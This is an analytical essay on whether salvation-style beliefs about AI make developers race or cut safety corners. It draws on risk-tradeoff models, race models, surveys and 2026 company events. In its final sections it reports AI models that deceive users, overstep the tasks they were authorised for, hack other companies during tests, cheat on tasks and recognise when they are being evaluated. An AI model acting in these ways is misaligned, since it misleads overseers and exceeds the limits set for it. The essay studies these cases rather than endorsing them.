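The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction people should accept for the sake of faster growth. In his simpler model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. He says plainly that he made up the figure for the risk. People should keep using the AI until

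$$v(c)=\frac{g}{\delta}$$

Here *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a person's yearly consumption. For the United States, Jones puts the value of a year of life at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. Since *g*/*δ* is 10, people should continue until they are rich enough for *v* to reach 10.

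How long people should run the AI before stopping depends on how quickly extra money loses its appeal, which economists measure with a number called *γ*. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold before people should stop, which takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, consumption has to grow by only 57 per cent, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, nobody should switch the AI on, because *g*/*δ* is then 5 and *v* is already 6.

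Jones's second model comes closer to what believers in the singularity expect. All the risk comes when people first use the AI, and success may bring infinite wealth immediately. Success may also cut the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that would be worth taking.

| *γ* | 10 per cent growth | Infinite wealth | 10 per cent growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
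|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When *γ* is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling, so infinite wealth adds surprisingly little. With *γ* at 2, an average American already enjoys six-sevenths of the maximum well-being that money could provide. Ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would supply half of the remaining seventh, once future benefits are discounted. Infinite wealth would add only the other half, or 7.1 per cent of the maximum. Longer life has no such ceiling in the model, so a person who might gain a century of life can reasonably accept a greater risk of losing the life she has.

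How much risk of extinction the promised benefits of AI would justify depends heavily on which of them someone believes in. Andreessen's promise of goods as cheap as pencils would justify very little. Kurzweil's promise of life for as long as people want it would justify much more, if he is right that AI can deliver it.

A longtermist, who gives great weight to future generations, could use Jones's model to defend either great caution about AI or great risk-taking. When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk of extinction in exchange for infinite wealth falls from 7.1 per cent to 3.1 per cent, because extinction would destroy more. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30 per cent to 91 per cent, because so many future people would benefit from longer lives.

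Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and they should accept less risk than his table allows. In his model, people choose either to use the AI or not to use it, though he notes that waiting until somebody has made it safer might be better. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option to pause. In August 2025 its author corrected an error in the code and found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

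### Why a believer might wait

Nick Bostrom spent much of his career warning about superintelligence, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he makes a careful case for accepting the danger. The paper considers only the interests of people alive today. It compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal condition, since all of these people will otherwise die.

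He assumes that an average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, the yearly chance of death would be about 0.07 per cent and life expectancy about 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability *x* of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\times 1400>40$$

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. The figure comes from comparing a launch today with no launch ever, but even Yudkowsky and Soares, whom Bostrom is answering, seem to want superintelligence eventually.

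Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose that $m_0$ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, $m_1$ is the death rate after it, and safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe at a steady rate *k*. His assumptions imply that people should launch when the risk has fallen to

$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+k}$$

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *k* is about 0.105. The next table uses this value for three possible prizes. Bostrom calculates the eight-month wait and the first two figures in the second column, and the rest follow from the same assumptions.

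| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Highest risk worth taking if the alternative is never | Risk at which to stop waiting | Wait if the risk starts at 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 6.4% | 11 years |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 18.6% | 8 months |
| Endless | Anything short of certain death | 19.2% | 5 months |

The table partly supports critics of the industry. Someone who hopes for 20 extra years should wait about eleven years, while someone who hopes for 1,400 years should wait less than one. But hoping for eternity instead of 1,400 years shortens the wait by only another three months. Once the possible gain is very large, surviving to benefit from it matters most, and people could die either while waiting or because the launch came too early. Bostrom similarly argues that even a life 10,000 times better would not make an immediate launch best in every case.

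The waits also depend heavily on the assumptions. If the risk starts at 50 per cent instead of 20, the wait for 1,400 years grows from eight months to more than nine years. If people discount future years by 3 per cent annually, the wait in the 20 per cent case grows to 2.6 years.

A simpler example shows why a believer might prefer to wait. Someone expects a successful launch to give her 1,000 years of life. If the risk of death is 20 per cent today, launching now gives her 800 years on average. If waiting ten years would halve the risk, and she has a 5 per cent chance of dying first, waiting gives her

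$$0.95\times 0.90\times 1000=855$$

She should wait, even without counting the ten years she lives in the meantime. Promising her 10,000 years would not change this, because it multiplies both sides by ten.

Her age could change this result. Waiting increases her expected years of life only if her chance of dying in those ten years is below one in nine. A fifty-year-old in a rich country has about a five per cent chance, and Sam Altman, who is 41, has a lower one. Ray Kurzweil is 78, an age at which a man has roughly an even chance of dying within ten years, so waiting would cut his expected 800 years to about 450. Bostrom's average person, who dies at a rate of 2.5 per cent a year, also should not wait a whole decade. Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

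People who hope AI will bring salvation do not necessarily want it developed quickly. A selfish believer in early middle age could want AI companies to slow down because she has so much to lose.

Bostrom argues that people should often develop AGI quickly and then hold it back for months or a few years before using it widely, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He thinks researchers will learn to control a powerful system fastest once they have it to study. In several of his scenarios, safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, 25 per cent for the next year, and much less after that. The plan depends on companies pausing once they have AGI, even though competitors may be close behind. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

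The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances and calls it accelerationism. At 58, he has more reason than most AI developers to hope for an early cure for ageing, but he fears an AI catastrophe before he reaches 65. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised Bostrom's argument in his newsletter under the headline "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*). At least one leader of an AI company therefore knows the argument well, but the summary does not show that he agrees with it, and Anthropic was racing for other reasons years before Bostrom wrote the paper.

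### Rivalry without belief

Competition alone could make AI development both faster and less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams, none of them motivated by hope of salvation. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

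A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team does not care who wins when *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose that no team knows how able anyone is, including itself. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount *ε* gains *ε*/*μ* in its chance of winning, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But it had a chance of 1/*n* of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster likelier by *ε* for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

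$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

With two hostile teams (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams, it is 80 per cent. If two teams are only half as hostile, neither cuts safety at all. When two hostile teams know each other's ability, the chance of disaster rises from 50 per cent to 67 per cent, because a leader with a rival close behind takes more risk.

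The model leaves out governments, and it assumes that less safety always means more speed, which is doubtful for a company whose customers want reliable products. But it shows that rational people can build something disastrous without any quasi-religious belief. Making the prize bigger for everyone does not change the result, which depends only on how winning, losing and disaster compare.

Beliefs can still matter by changing how much enmity there is between competitors. Someone who thinks that only he can be trusted with AI will dread a rival's success, so he will cut more corners on safety. Max Tegmark described the heads of the big AI companies in much these terms when he compared them to prophets. By contrast, someone who sincerely expects superintelligence to save everyone, whoever builds it, has little reason to race, so in the model he would be the safest competitor.

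OpenAI promised to behave like that believer in its 2018 charter, which said it would stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. In November 2026 OpenAI was still competing hard, and released a new flagship model within days of Anthropic's, though it could say that no rival yet qualifies.

Google's response to ChatGPT shows how rivalry can rush a release. The *New York Times* reported that Google's managers declared a "code red" in December 2022, and three months later the company opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that one employee who tested Bard had called it a "pathological liar", and that a manager had overruled a risk assessment that found it unready. Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, was trying to provoke Google. "I want people to know that we made them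 dance," he told The Verge. Google's executives did consult Larry Page, whose reported views on machines succeeding humans are among the most extreme in the industry, but fear for the search business is enough to explain the rush.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that competition, profit and speed pull AI development away from safety, and that the underlying problem is an economy organised around endless growth. They think effective accelerationism is influencing AI development, but its faith in markets worries them more than its faith in technology. They propose treating AI as a commons and preferring tools to autonomous agents. They do not show how much of the haste comes from the economic system and how much from the ideology, and the two are hard to separate when the ideology praises the system.

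Competition can also make it futile for one company to delay, even if nobody holds quasi-religious beliefs about AI. If the other companies continue, AI arrives at nearly the same time anyway, so an executive who says "somebody else will build it" may be describing the market. The belief that AI is inevitable would do further harm if it persuaded people that even governments acting together could not slow AI down.

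In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) suspect that such beliefs do make AI development faster or less careful. They compared Andreessen's manifesto with a problem statement from Yudkowsky's institute and the research philosophy of Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR. They argue that all three camps treat AI's course as largely fixed, which narrows the policies that governments consider. That description fits Andreessen better than the others. Yudkowsky's institute wants governments to halt or strictly control AI, which would make no sense if nothing could stop it, and DAIR says communities can refuse harmful systems. Comparing three texts also cannot show how they affected what any government did.

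Inevitability is also a common theme in places with little interest in the singularity. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all present AI as inevitable and disruptive. Governments have an ordinary reason to say so, because it helps them justify spending on AI.

### What leaders write

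The most systematic evidence on what the people in charge of AI believe comes from *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025). Pérez-Urbina identified 19 people with great power over AI, mostly heads of companies and investment firms, and searched 14 texts that seven of them published between 2017 and 2025 for signs of the doctrine. The doctrine is an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems, and it includes a "quasi-religious confidence" in technology's power.

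Pérez-Urbina labelled the texts sentence by sentence. He then counted statements for and against the doctrine per thousand words, giving the more central ones double weight. A 2,000-word essay with six sentences that call technology the engine of progress would score six points for the doctrine, and statements against the doctrine would reduce the total. He found that:

- Ten of the 14 texts combined a nearly utopian future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress.
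- Thirteen acknowledged risks but then went on to justify or manage them, often with more technology. The exception was Andreessen's manifesto, which acknowledged no concerns at all.
- Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one.

Views of the doctrine ranged from Andreessen's at one extreme to Dario Amodei's, in a 2023 speech about Anthropic's safety policy, at the other. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, went from slightly critical of it in 2020 to strongly supportive in 2025.

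The scores measure enthusiasm better than they measure faith. A forecast that AI will greatly improve the world counts as a sign of the doctrine whether or not the author has good evidence for it. So does proposing a technical solution to a technical problem, although software faults usually need software repairs. Two texts per author is also a small sample, and a speech at a safety summit will sound more cautious than a manifesto. The study leaves out Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis because they had published nothing that met its criteria.

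Pérez-Urbina does not claim that these texts changed what anyone built, and says that finding out would take other methods. He attributes the rise in enthusiasm after ChatGPT to technical breakthroughs, a surge in investment, competition with China and support from the Trump administration. In his account, these conditions mostly shaped how leaders talked, rather than the other way around.

### What researchers and the public think

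Surveys of researchers mostly measure their expectations, not their quasi-religious beliefs. O'Neill and colleagues cite a large survey in which about two thirds of computer scientists thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to catastrophic outcomes such as human extinction. In Jones's second model, with *γ* at 2, a 10 per cent risk would be too high even in exchange for infinite wealth, but acceptable in exchange for a doubled lifespan. Someone who gives that answer and still works on AI may be hoping for a very long life. She may also think that her work makes AI safer, or that it makes no difference because others would do it, or she may need the salary.

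Another survey makes the industry look much less worried about the end of the world. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, and that it was not among the top ten concerns. The team sorted thousands of written answers by hand, so its judgment affected the categories. The two surveys are still compatible, because a person can think there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and worry more about misinformation, which she considers certain.

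Researchers who disagree about extinction risk often disagree about ordinary technical questions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes respondents on the biggest misconceptions about catastrophic risk. One wrote that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all", while another thought the mistake was to assume that the warnings concerned only language models. Neither claim depends on faith, though either could be wrong.

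The most powerful people in AI may not think like the average researcher. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their signatures weaken the idea that faith in progress had blinded them to danger. All three companies still went on building more powerful models, which shows that sincere-sounding beliefs, hopeful or fearful, are a poor guide to what a company will do when its rivals are advancing.

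Gebru and Torres make a different causal claim, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim, with more than 10,000 participants from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a research initiative in Zurich. People who read dramatic warnings became more concerned about catastrophe but remained just as concerned about current problems.

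This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, because people chosen at random to read the warnings did not lose interest in anything else. But it applies only to individual members of the public shortly after reading. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that funders and regulators might behave differently. A reader can worry about two causes at once, but a foundation with a fixed budget has to give less to one if it gives more to the other.

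Warnings of extinction may also do little to build public pressure to slow AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises more when campaigners talk instead about jobs, relationships and mental health. Some of the researchers work for organisations that want the public to mobilise, which could bias them but also gives them a reason to find out which messages work.

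None of these surveys or experiments measured whether a developer who expects salvation releases models sooner or tests them less. Answering that question requires looking at what developers did.

### What the companies did in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of a flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. The decision seems to count against the idea that quasi-religious beliefs make developers careless. If they did, one might expect OpenAI to be the most reckless company, since it has the most religious stories attached to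 it, including the chant, the burned effigy and the talk of a rapture.

Shelving the model delayed OpenAI's next release until after a competitor's. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, about a week later. But the company had good commercial and legal reasons to accept the delay. Customers do not want an agent that deceives them, and Florida was already suing OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the decision was due to fear of a disaster and how much to fear of a lawsuit.

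On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman went further and proposed that AI companies agree on limits on how far their systems may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each limit. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. A successionist could not say that sincerely, and few people who saw superintelligence as their salvation would say it.

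Proposing limits demands less of a company than delaying its own work, however, because the company gives up nothing until competitors agree. Limits would also affect rivals, and the choice of how to measure a model's capability could favour one company over another. OpenAI suggested using a model's success at predicting text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure was easy to game and missed much of what makes a model capable. Meanwhile, OpenAI was still aiming to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a goal it had repeated in *Research acceleration* (2026).

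*Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the security startup Gray Swan, compares how often different companies' AI agents cheat on the tasks people give them, across 25 scenarios. The last column of the table summarizes how people at each company have talked about AI.

| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating | What people there have said |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | "Feel the AGI!" |
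| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Amodei rejects religious language |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Mostly the language of business, despite Page |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Musk likened AI to "summoning the demon" |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | As above |

Religious talk at a company does not predict how often its models cheat in these results. The company that burned an effigy has the lowest cheating rate, and the man who feared a demon runs a company with one of the highest. The rates for Google's two models differ nearly eightfold although the same people run the company, so that difference must come from something else, such as how much training and testing each model received.

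The tracker is only weak evidence about care in general. An agent that never cheats on a task could still be dangerous in other ways, and a cheap model may cheat more because it is less capable. Some models may also behave better because they recognise a test. According to OpenAI's system card, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated.

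Companies that say little about salvation have also raced to develop AI. Amazon has invested heavily in data centres and Anthropic, and Baidu and DeepSeek are pursuing AGI in China. Meta and Google confirmed in 2026 that their models had entered real companies' systems during security tests, as Anthropic's had. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Since three companies with different cultures made the same mistake, fast-moving engineering seems a more likely cause than their beliefs.

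A fair test would compare companies that differed only in their beliefs, and no such companies exist. OpenAI and Anthropic have more safety researchers than most of their competitors, partly because their founders worried about extinction. But they also receive more attention from regulators, courts and journalists, which could affect how careful they are. The work may also lead to the belief, since people who spend years building a technology and own shares in the company have reason to think it important. And talk of building a god can help a company raise money or recruit staff whether or not its leaders believe it.

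### People who gave something up

Individuals are sometimes easier to interpret than companies, because some have had to choose between a belief and a great deal of money. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he expected to lose about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI apologised and dropped the condition, and he kept his shares.

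OpenAI's contract used money to silence doubters, as many companies' contracts do, rather than the shame that a congregation might use if it treated doubt as a sin. Doubt has not been rare among the staff who stayed, either. The employees who endorsed pacing AI in July 2026 did so publicly while still employed.

Kokotajlo's refusal is good evidence that a belief changed what he did, since it went against his financial interest. But he acted on a fear of what AI might do, which led him towards caution. People who hope for salvation from AI rarely face such a choice, because they can found a company, take investors' money and become rich while working towards superintelligence. Their conduct is therefore consistent with both faith and greed. Stronger evidence of faith would be someone giving up a fortune to make AI arrive sooner. The closest case is Guillaume Verdon, who moved back to his parents'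 house, but he was starting a company at the time and may have hoped to profit from it.
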